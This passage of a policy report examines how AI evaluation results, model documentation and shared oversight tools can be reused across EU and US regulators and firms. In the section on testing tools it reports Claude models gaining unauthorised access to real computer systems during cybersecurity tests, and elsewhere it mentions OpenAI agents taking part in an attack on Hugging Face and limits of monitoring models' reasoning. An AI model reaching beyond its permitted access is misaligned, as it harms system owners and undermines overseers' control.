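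Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full approval at the new middle level in the autumn of 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that nearly 100 products had started the new process, including some from Anthropic, and that a ChatGPT product already had a pilot approval. So leading AI developers are using the faster route along with smaller rivals. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies reuse the new approvals more often, because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse counts on July 17, 2026.

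## Measurements of whether AI evaluation results can be reused

A generic drug maker can rely on another company's trials because a cheap blood test shows the two products are equivalent. AI developers have no such test, so anyone relying on an existing result has to know exactly what the tester did. In 2026, two overlapping teams of researchers checked how often published AI results include that information. Most of these results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

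### What a usable record contains

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI test results. Each record covers one run of tests on one model and has five blocks.

| Block | What it records | Why a second user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and where the result appeared | A developer testing its own model has a different interest from an outside laboratory |
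| Model | Which model, and which hosting service or software ran it | The same model can answer differently on two services |
| Configuration | Settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length | A short limit can cut off a correct answer |
| Results | The score, how the tester calculated it and how uncertain it is | A score of 0.31 is good on a scale of toxicity and poor on a scale of working code |
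| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, answer and mark | Someone else can check the marking |

The format accepts incomplete records. If a tester never published the settings, the record lists them as missing, with no default filled in. This let the researchers include old results, but it also means a record can meet the format and still be useless to a regulator.

### Gaps in the published results

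By May 2026 the collection held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, in 31 formats. The formats had to be converted, and many results also lacked information that conversion could not restore.

One source gave LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, a score of 63.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and another gave it 48.8 percent. The sources used different evaluation harnesses, the software that runs a test on a model and scores its answers. For example, one harness may prompt the model to write the letter of its answer, while another compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer. Batzner and colleagues record both scores with their harnesses and do not decide which is right, but a regulator would have to. If a law set a limit of 55 percent on a test of some dangerous ability, a gap like this could put the same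 model above or below the limit, depending on the harness.

Averaged across the 31 formats with equal weight, 27 percent of results include the service that ran the model, and 23 percent include the temperature. Of all results, only about 2 percent include the service, because the formats with the most results record the least. These figures may overstate the problem somewhat, because about 71 percent of the results came through one website that gathers scores from research papers, and some of the missing settings may be in the papers' text.

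Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the new scores with the official ones, question by question. On a test of factual recall, about 92 percent of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the answers. On a reasoning test, the official records for one family of models contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the rerun produced real answers that earned low scores. The scores on a third benchmark could not be compared because a change in the order of the data had made the software pick different questions. Anyone who had only the final scores would probably have missed these faults.

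Two results can also share a name without measuring the same quantity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower figure is better. The formula is

e^(L/N),

where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some software counts the length in tokens and some in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words.

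Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in the collection would cost between $221,000 and $368,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and add 60 percent for a second AI model that marks the answers. With a very cheap model and no marking, the total would be about $4,000, which they consider unrealistic. These figures exclude repeated runs, human markers and tests of agents, which would cost far more.

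The estimate works out at $0.96 to $1.60 per result. A developer that reuses one ordinary benchmark score therefore saves almost nothing, and reuse is worthwhile mainly for expensive tests. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents took part. That investigation cost more than the high estimate for repeating the whole collection.

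### How often results can be checked

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Their audit drew on the same collection, so it is a closer look at much of the same evidence.

| What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Pairs of a model and a test that only one party has reported | 98.2% of 49,865 |
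| Comparisons between organisations in which scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 |

The 96.5 percent is striking because the standard was so low. An ordinary benchmark result passed if its report included the temperature and the maximum answer length. Reports of agent tests also had to include the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent, and none included the plan or the limits. Developers did worse than outside testers. Across 180 model-test pairs that both had reported, outside testers supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while developers supplied none.

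The 51.9 percent is weaker evidence. It represents 94 of 181 groups of results, and the share with diverging scores falls to 7.2 percent across all the pairs that more than one party reported. The 5 percent limit also ignores chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, which hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives an example. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, so two careful laboratories could easily differ by more than five points. The audit shows that published scores often disagree when organisations test the same thing, but not whether the cause is bad testing, different settings or chance.

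The 98.2 percent figure matters more for reuse because if only one party has tested a model, nobody can tell whether another tester would get the same result. Newcomers are also likely to have the fewest evaluation results, since five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that testers evaluated most often.

### Why a safety result belongs to one version of a model

Most of these data come from tests of general ability. None of the 25 most common benchmarks in the collection tests whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks, which are among the main concerns of the state laws. The risk assessment summaries that those laws require are not enough to rerun a test.

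A safety result for one version of a model also may not hold for other versions with the same name. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists ways in which versions can differ, such as being fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or protected by different safeguards. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 100 questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon. The version without safeguards might answer 60 of them usefully, the public version 3, and a customer's fine-tuned copy of the public version 25. All three numbers would be correct, but the 60 would measure what the model knows, and the 3 would measure how well the safeguards work.

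The Code requires tests of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Evaluators must have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer must check whether attackers can get round the safeguards. If the developer later changes only a filter that blocks dangerous questions, the test results for the model's underlying knowledge still hold, but those for the filter do not. The main fields of Batzner and colleagues' format do not cover safeguards, although a tester can add them as extra details.

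Agents add another source of variation, because an agent consists of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Batzner and colleagues tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same benchmark, running each with two different software programs. One program cost less to run with both versions, but it made one version much more accurate and the other less accurate. A safety record for an agent therefore has to describe the software as well as the model.

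### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have tried to produce evaluation results that testers in several countries can trust. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, belong to a network of AI safety institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on the February exercise, which tested safety across languages.

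*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise, which tested agents. In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU testers gave two models the same hacking tasks with the same starting settings, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success and did not affect the other's. One model used up its computing allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance hardly helped.

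This is more encouraging than the figures for published benchmarks. Moderate differences in settings may not spoil a comparison when institutes agree on a setup. But the effect of temperature depended on the model, so a tester cannot safely assume that a setting will not matter for a new model.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. Two AI models marked the agents' behaviour, and so did people. Depending on the language, one AI marker disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI markers were usually more lenient, and in one task they classified a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. A safety result that only an AI model has marked is therefore a poor basis for another regulator's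 decision.

The exercises provide little evidence on whether regulators would accept one another's findings, because the institutes ran them to improve their methods. The July report doesn't name the models, so nobody could use it as a safety record for a product.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Canada is a high-income country, so national income does not fully explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country chose this role. An institute that cannot run a test has to trust another's result and is poorly placed to notice a mistake.

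Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the July one. In July 2026 the network instead finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers settings, scoring and logs, which make up much of the information now missing from published results.

### The EU rule on similarly safe models

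The EU's Code of Practice already lets an assessment of one model replace part of the work on another. For a given risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

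The developer may then skip the outside evaluation of that risk and does not have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model. It still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. This may mostly save time, since under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The reference model must have been on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, but for another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

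| Developer | Likely reference model | Can it use the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader releasing a smaller version of its best model | Its own best model | Probably |
| A newcomer releasing its first frontier model | A leader's closed model | Hardly, since it lacks the parameters and internal tests |
| A firm adapting an open-weight model | The original model | Perhaps, if it can also get the safety information |
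| A developer whose model is more capable than all earlier ones | None | No |

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, its largest model, is safe and gives the smaller Sonnet similar safeguards, it can use the rule to avoid an outside evaluation of Sonnet. A newcomer with an equally capable model would have to pay for one.

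The visibility condition therefore favours developers that already have an assessed model. Others could still argue that published information gives them enough visibility into a rival's model, but they would have to leave a wide safety margin for what they do not know. They would also depend on what happens at the rival, because a developer whose reference model loses its status as safe has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

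The condition is reasonable, since two models can have equal scores and very different safeguards. The AI Office could do what the FDA does for generic drugs, because it receives the leaders' reports and could confidentially compare a newcomer's model with them. That would help newcomers whose models are less capable than the leaders'. But researchers would first have to show that light-weight benchmarks predict risk as reliably as a blood test predicts a drug's effect, which nobody has done yet.

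Few companies can use the rule. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the EU's computing threshold unless the Commission changed it. The lack of a reference model would then affect many more newcomers.

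### Reuse by several regulators

Reuse of evaluation results across regulators is the most practical kind because, if both regulators examine the same version of a model, neither needs to prove that two products are equivalent. The evaluation record would have to identify the version, settings and safeguards, and the second regulator would have to trust the tester.

Trusting the results is the harder part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of the company's private information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A regulator in Paris could use such a label to see how thorough a test in California had been. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent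 organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, as The Next Web reported. Other states could use those organisations' results if they accepted California's certification.

Regulators have a security reason to limit what they share, since a record of how testers got round a model's safeguards could show an attacker how to do the same. ISED recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. These limits need not prevent reuse, since a regulator can rely on a conclusion without publishing the evidence.

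Reusing evaluation results would save little for now, because few laws require the same tests. It would save more if several states required regular independent testing like that proposed in Massachusetts. CSIS found that the state bills share core priorities with approaches abroad, though they don't fully align.

### Reuse by firms that build on a model

Even a firm that hosts an open-weight model unchanged cannot simply adopt the original developer's results, because the same parameters can give different answers on different hosting software. The firm would have to run the model with the recorded settings or repeat a sample of the test. It would also need the same safeguards, since a filter on the original developer's service is not included with the parameters.

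Firms that change a model can reuse fewer of the developer's evaluation results. A company that makes hospital software could still start from the developer's test of the model's knowledge. But fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals, so the company would have to repeat the safeguard tests. Giving the model access to patient records also creates risks that the developer never tested for.

Liability makes firms cautious about relying on a developer's results even when the technical case is good. Suppose the developer's test missed a fault and the hospital software harmed a patient. The state laws forbid developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is different from making an honest mistake in a test. Unless the contract says who pays, the software company may be responsible for harm it could not have detected. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but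 a small firm may have to accept whatever the developer offers. A standard contract that made the developer responsible for specified results, under specified settings, would make reuse safer for small firms, but it would also give developers a reason to publish less or to charge for the risk.

### Reuse by rival developers

A newcomer can rarely use a rival's results, but it can use the rival's tests, along with research that does not depend on a particular model, such as a study of how an attack would unfold. The Code's recitals encourage developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. The Code also allows developers to rely on joint forecasts, but it does not require them to share anything.

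Publishing a test can ruin it, because the questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Testers can place a marker in published questions to make such leaks easier to detect, but a developer could still train on similar questions that it generated from the originals. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large part of each test private. Answers to questions about weapons or cyberattacks could also help an attacker, so ISED would limit these questions to vetted recipients with a legitimate need. Established developers probably have the secure systems and government contacts to pass such vetting, while a newcomer may have to build them first.

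A neutral organisation could hold the questions and test every developer's model. ISED considers this a suitable role for impartial bodies, including the network's members. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build and $100,000 to run on one model. Four developers would spend $2.1 million each if they built their own tests, or $600,000 each if they split the cost of building one. If a public institute paid to build it, a newcomer would pay only the $100,000 to run it.

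The neutral organisation also has to protect its questions from the companies it tests. If it sends them to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer could record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Under the EU's Code, developers may not store or analyse the questions from outside evaluations without the evaluators' permission, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they comply. A test that many developers use also has more chances to leak. The organisation would have to keep writing new questions, so part of the $2 million would become a recurring cost.

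## What model documentation contains and who can rely on it

Model documentation is the written record of how a developer trained an AI model, what the model is for and what it needs to run. Regulators and customers need this information as well as test results. The EU and the American states both require documentation, but for different readers.

### The European documents

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. One set describes the model's design, training, data and energy use for the authorities. Developers must supply it only when the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, requests it, and national regulators go through the AI Office. The other set explains what the model can do and how to connect it to other software. Developers must give it to downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their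 own products, without waiting for a request. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of each set.

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two in one Model Documentation Form. Each field has boxes that show who receives the answer.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
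| Model name, intended uses, types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Precise figure | Range | Range |
| Computation used for training | Precise figure | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training methods and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The form's recommended answer lengths add up to about 3,000 words, so a developer that has kept good records can fill it in with little work. Developers that sign the Code must keep old versions of their completed forms for ten years. They must also answer a downstream firm's reasonable questions within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The right to ask matters because the form has no field for safety test results. For models with systemic risk, the Code covers those results in its safety chapter.

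The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the voluntary Code, from Google and OpenAI to small firms such as Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that its documentation complies. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, are not on the list.

### The American documents

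The state laws make public most of the documents they require. Anyone can read a large developer's safety framework or the transparency report for a new model, but the laws give a firm that builds on the model no right to ask questions. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use go only to the state.

No state prescribes a template. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found the required contents almost identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, and New York how it "handles" them. Developers that redact a document must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

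### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. Thirty-four items cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead the group that wrote the EU form.

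The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The drop in 2025 overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced many of the items, set a higher bar for others and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used to train its model, but in 2025 it withheld this figure.

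| Group | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google or OpenAI, so the cost of writing documents cannot be the main reason the larger companies disclose less. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they buy. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each company prioritizes transparency.

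Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Most companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions.

A legal duty may not produce much more detail. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI published a short, general description, and Google published one brief statement covering all its generative AI services. The separate state safety laws also leave the level of detail largely to the developer.

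Documents can also change after someone has relied on them. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to frontier developers' safety frameworks. The EU form has a date and version number, which would let a reader notice a change. The state laws require developers to publish and justify only material changes.

### A small firm that fine-tunes a model

Suppose a company with 30 employees fine-tunes another developer's model to write hospital discharge letters and sells the result in Europe. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the company becomes a "provider", the Act's term for the party responsible for a model, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but the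 Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so

computation for the modification / computation for the original ≈ new data / original data.

If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would become a provider only after training on about 5 trillion. Training three times on a million 500-token discharge letters would use 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of the original total. Comparing token counts is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts of its own. The guidelines also leave unclear whether repeated modifications count together, and the law firm Orrick advises companies to keep a running total (*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025).

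If the company did cross the line, the original documents would do much of the work for the first two duties in the table.

| Provider's duty | What the company must do | What it can take from the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Describe its changes and new data | The description of the original model, which it names in the form |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Describe its changes | The information the original developer already supplies |
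| Copyright policy | Apply one to its new data | Nothing that covers the new data |
| Public summary of training data | Summarise its new data | The summary of the original data |
| Representative in the EU | Appoint one if it is based elsewhere | Nothing |
| Systemic risk duties, if the original model has such risk | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Background for its own assessment |

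The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright and data duties to the modification, but not the systemic risk duties, because the Commission thinks the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. A small company is unlikely to face the systemic risk duties, because a third of the threshold for systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and The Future Society estimated the investment behind a model of 10^24 operations at €61 million.

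If the company stays below the threshold, it has no provider duties for the model under the guidelines. The state laws do not apply to it either, because it uses far less than 10^26 operations itself. It may still have duties for the finished hospital product, and it needs the original developer's information to meet them.

Orrick reads the rules as requiring the original developer to document the fine-tuned model too, even though it did not make the changes, and possibly the smaller firm if that firm sells the model under its own name. Orrick therefore advises developers to require customers by contract to report modifications, allow audits, pay for updated documents and cover any fines caused by their breaches. A small firm exempt under the guidelines could still take on much of the burden by signing such a contract.

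Downstream reuse therefore works fairly well in principle, because the Act lets a modifier add to the existing record instead of writing a new one. But reuse depends on the original developer having a good record and sharing it on reasonable terms.

### When the original documentation is poor

A company applying the one-third test needs to know how much computation the original developer used, but the EU form does not give that figure to downstream firms. If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

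These substitutes can be far lower than the true threshold. If the developer used 6 × 10^24 operations but never published the figure, the true threshold would be 2 × 10^24, while the substitute would be about 3.3 × 10^22, or 60 times lower. A company that used 10^23 operations to modify the model would count as a provider, although it used less than 2 percent of the original computation. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on the discharge letters would still fall below the substitute, since it would take roughly 6 × 10^20 operations. The problem would affect firms that make larger modifications, such as retraining an open model for a new language.

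Many open-weight models need neither set of documents, because the Act exempts openly released models without systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer qualifies if it releases the model under a free and open licence, makes the parameters and basic information public, and does not charge for it. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users does not qualify. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

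If the hospital company became the provider of a modified open model, it would not be in breach merely because the original documentation was poor, since it would have to document only its own changes. The company could read the architecture and parameter count from the files and run its own tests, but it could not work out where the training data came from or what dangers the developer found, so it could not pass that information on.

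Open-weight developers differ widely in how much they disclose. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A small firm may therefore have to choose between a closed model with better documentation and stricter contract terms, and an open one that it can alter freely but must investigate itself. Orrick warns that open-model developers can't freely add reporting duties to their licences, because they could lose the exemption if they impose too many restrictions.

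### One document for several regulators

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue that consistent rules across countries would lower barriers to entry. Whether they would for AI developers depends on how much the required documents overlap and how many regulators a newcomer faces.

One framework and one report per model should satisfy both California and New York, but the EU form overlaps less. Only four of the seven basic items in California's transparency report have a counterpart in the form: the release date, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The form's fields on training data, computation and energy have no equivalent in California's report.

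Safety frameworks have more in common. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and voluntary commitments and found that all called for a published framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out. A developer could write one framework for the shared risks and add a European chapter. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to models that developers use internally. It proposes one list of information on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, from which developers could prepare both public system cards and private reports to California, New York and the EU.

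Suppose, for illustration, that a separate set of documents for one model costs $300,000 per authority and that adapting an existing set costs $50,000. Documents for four authorities (California, New York, Illinois and the EU) would then cost $1.2 million per model if prepared separately, or $450,000 if one set were adapted for the other three.

| Developer | Models a year | Authorities | Yearly saving | Share of revenue |
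|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational leader, $50 billion revenue | 6 | 4 | $4.5 million | 0.009% |
| Newcomer selling in America and Europe, $600 million revenue | 1 | 4 | $750,000 | 0.125% |
| Newcomer selling only in America, $600 million revenue | 1 | 3 | $500,000 | 0.083% |
| Newcomer below the American computing threshold, $100 million revenue | 1 | 1 | None | None |

The leader saves six times as much money as the newcomer that sells in both markets, but the newcomer saves about 14 times as much as a share of revenue. The newcomer's saving is still only an eighth of a percent of its revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether a firm enters the market. The real saving would be smaller, because the state laws already let developers use one document for several states.

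Newcomers with smaller models would gain nothing from an agreement between regulators, because only the EU regulates them. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking about 15 models between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26, and only three above the American one. A simpler European form would be more useful to most developers with models between the two thresholds.

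### Trade secrets

Developers object that detailed documentation would help their competitors. In challenging AB 2013, xAI argued that disclosure would give rivals a "roadmap to learn how companies like xAI are developing" their models. The objection is strongest for how developers choose and process training data, which a rival could copy without paying for the failed experiments behind it. A newcomer whose main advantage is a cheaper training method may have more to lose from disclosure than a leader, since leaders have the money and computing power to copy the method quickly.

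Defenders of documentation can reply that regulators do not need to make everything public. Under the EU form, companies give the most sensitive facts only to the authorities, which must keep them confidential and may request only what they strictly need for a stated purpose. The American laws allow redactions. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it may have less to hide.

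The reply is convincing on whether regulators should see the documents, but confidentiality still keeps rivals from getting the documents and reusing them. The most useful exceptions to confidentiality would be facts that matter for safety and reveal little about training, such as known failures, safeguards that fine-tuning weakens, and the methods used in safety tests.

A similar approach could fix the one-third test. Publishing the exact threshold for a model would reveal its training computation, since anyone could multiply by three. The AI Office can request that number from the developer, so it could tell a small firm in confidence whether a planned modification would exceed the threshold.

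## Shared oversight tools and how much compliance work they replace

Test results rarely transfer from one developer's model to another's, but the software that produces them can run on almost any model. Much of this software is already free. A new developer can download tools for testing a model, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it, handling incidents and checking which laws apply.

### Running tests

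Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released the evaluation harness Inspect in May 2024. Researchers use it to build multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. AISI also maintains a collection of ready-made tests. It gave the total as more than 200 in its June 2026 announcement but gives over 1,000 in its list of add-ons, so the two figures probably cover different things.

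An AI agent that runs code could damage the tester's computers, so testers need a sandbox as well as a harness. A sandbox is an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it. AISI gives away add-ons that create several kinds of sandbox, and uses them in its own work. Outside organisations have also added to the project. Anthropic, for example, maintains Petri, which generates test scenarios automatically. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect itself.

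Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, dropped its own harness after a three-month trial of Inspect. It said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments' institutions have adopted it. Public figures on the savings are scarce. If Apollo's "months" meant half a year of work for three engineers, each paid the €425,000 a year used in the earlier estimate for a newcomer's testing team, Inspect would save about €640,000 once, less than a tenth of that team's yearly cost.

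The saving is larger if the newcomer also uses the ready-made tests and sandboxes. But it still has to choose tests that suit its model, connect them, and check that the environment works as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' behaviour.

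### Filters, monitoring and incident reports

A safety classifier sorts messages into safe and unsafe. It usually learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled, and the developer has to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a free open-weight model that instead takes a written policy along with each message, classifies the message under that policy, and outputs its reasoning. A newcomer can therefore start filtering without collecting examples first.

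OpenAI tested the model on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger version scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent. These scores are better than they sound, since a filter that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

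A free filter also costs money to run. OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its total computing on the internal version of this tool in some launches. This expense grows with sales, unlike a testing team's salaries, so it does less to keep newcomers out.

Each developer also has to tune its filter. Suppose a service handles a million harmless messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them. If one person can review 500 messages a day, the developer needs ten reviewers. A looser setting that flags 0.1 percent would need only two but let more harmful messages through. The right setting depends on who uses the service and what they ask, so one developer cannot simply copy another's. At a 2026 child safety hackathon, companies brought in senior engineers to help others test and integrate shared tools, according to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*.

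Meridian Labs and the research organisation Transluce offer monitoring software that searches long transcripts of agents' work. It saves reading time, but staff still have to decide what counts as suspicious and follow it up. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

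Free tools for handling incidents come mostly from online moderation. ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded with $27 million, maintains two of them. Osprey, which Discord donated, helps staff investigate harmful activity, and Coop manages the queue of cases for human review. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, companies can run Coop on their own computers. ROOST names Kyodo as a small team that uses it.

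Coop can also prepare reports of child abuse images for the American clearinghouse that receives them. This feature is worth building because many companies report to that one clearinghouse. AI incident reports go to a different authority in each state, so a shared reporting tool would be more useful if the states agreed on one form.

| Job | What a shared tool replaces | What each developer still has to do |
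|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The harness, sandboxes, logs and many standard tests | Choose and adapt tests, check the set-up, have experts interpret results |
| Filtering | Collecting examples and training a first classifier | Write the policy, tune the filter, pay for computing |
| Monitoring | Software for searching transcripts | Define suspicious behaviour and investigate alerts |
| Reporting incidents | The case queue and some report forms | Establish what happened and whether the law requires a report |

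### Legal compliance checkers

Free online checkers ask a company about its AI product and list the parts of the EU AI Act that apply. The most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkers, of which companies made six, non-profits two, universities two, the European Commission one and an independent developer one.

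| Part of the Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 10 |
| Whether a product is high-risk | 10 |
| Whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk | 9 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 7 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | 6 |
| Each of the seven main requirements for high-risk products, such as data quality and human oversight | 4 or 5 |

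The checkers are therefore better at identifying a company's category than what it has to do next. A few questions can settle the category, but the duties depend on evidence about data, logs and staff that a questionnaire doesn't collect.

Tao and colleagues also tested eight of the checkers on six fictional products, including an email spam filter and software that screens job applications. In the average report, 65 percent of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". The reports often left users unsure which missing fact would settle the question, though some caution is proper in legal advice. Only four of the eight checkers identified the user's legal role, although the Act gives the maker of a system different duties from a company that uses it.

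Some answers were wrong. One checker treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. One chatbot classified a product as banned when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors. But none of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, and a better model cannot correct for facts that the user left out. Tao and colleagues did not check every report for legal accuracy, so the study gives no overall error rate.

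A compliance checker can replace a first conversation with a lawyer, but a start-up that learns its product is high-risk still has to build a quality management system, which CEPS estimated would cost €193,000 or more. Marino and Lane write that full automation would require one program to inspect an AI system continuously and another to repair any breach the first one finds. The first program would need complete and current information about the system, including data from outside suppliers, and verifying such information remotely remains an unsolved problem.

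### Duties that wait for automation

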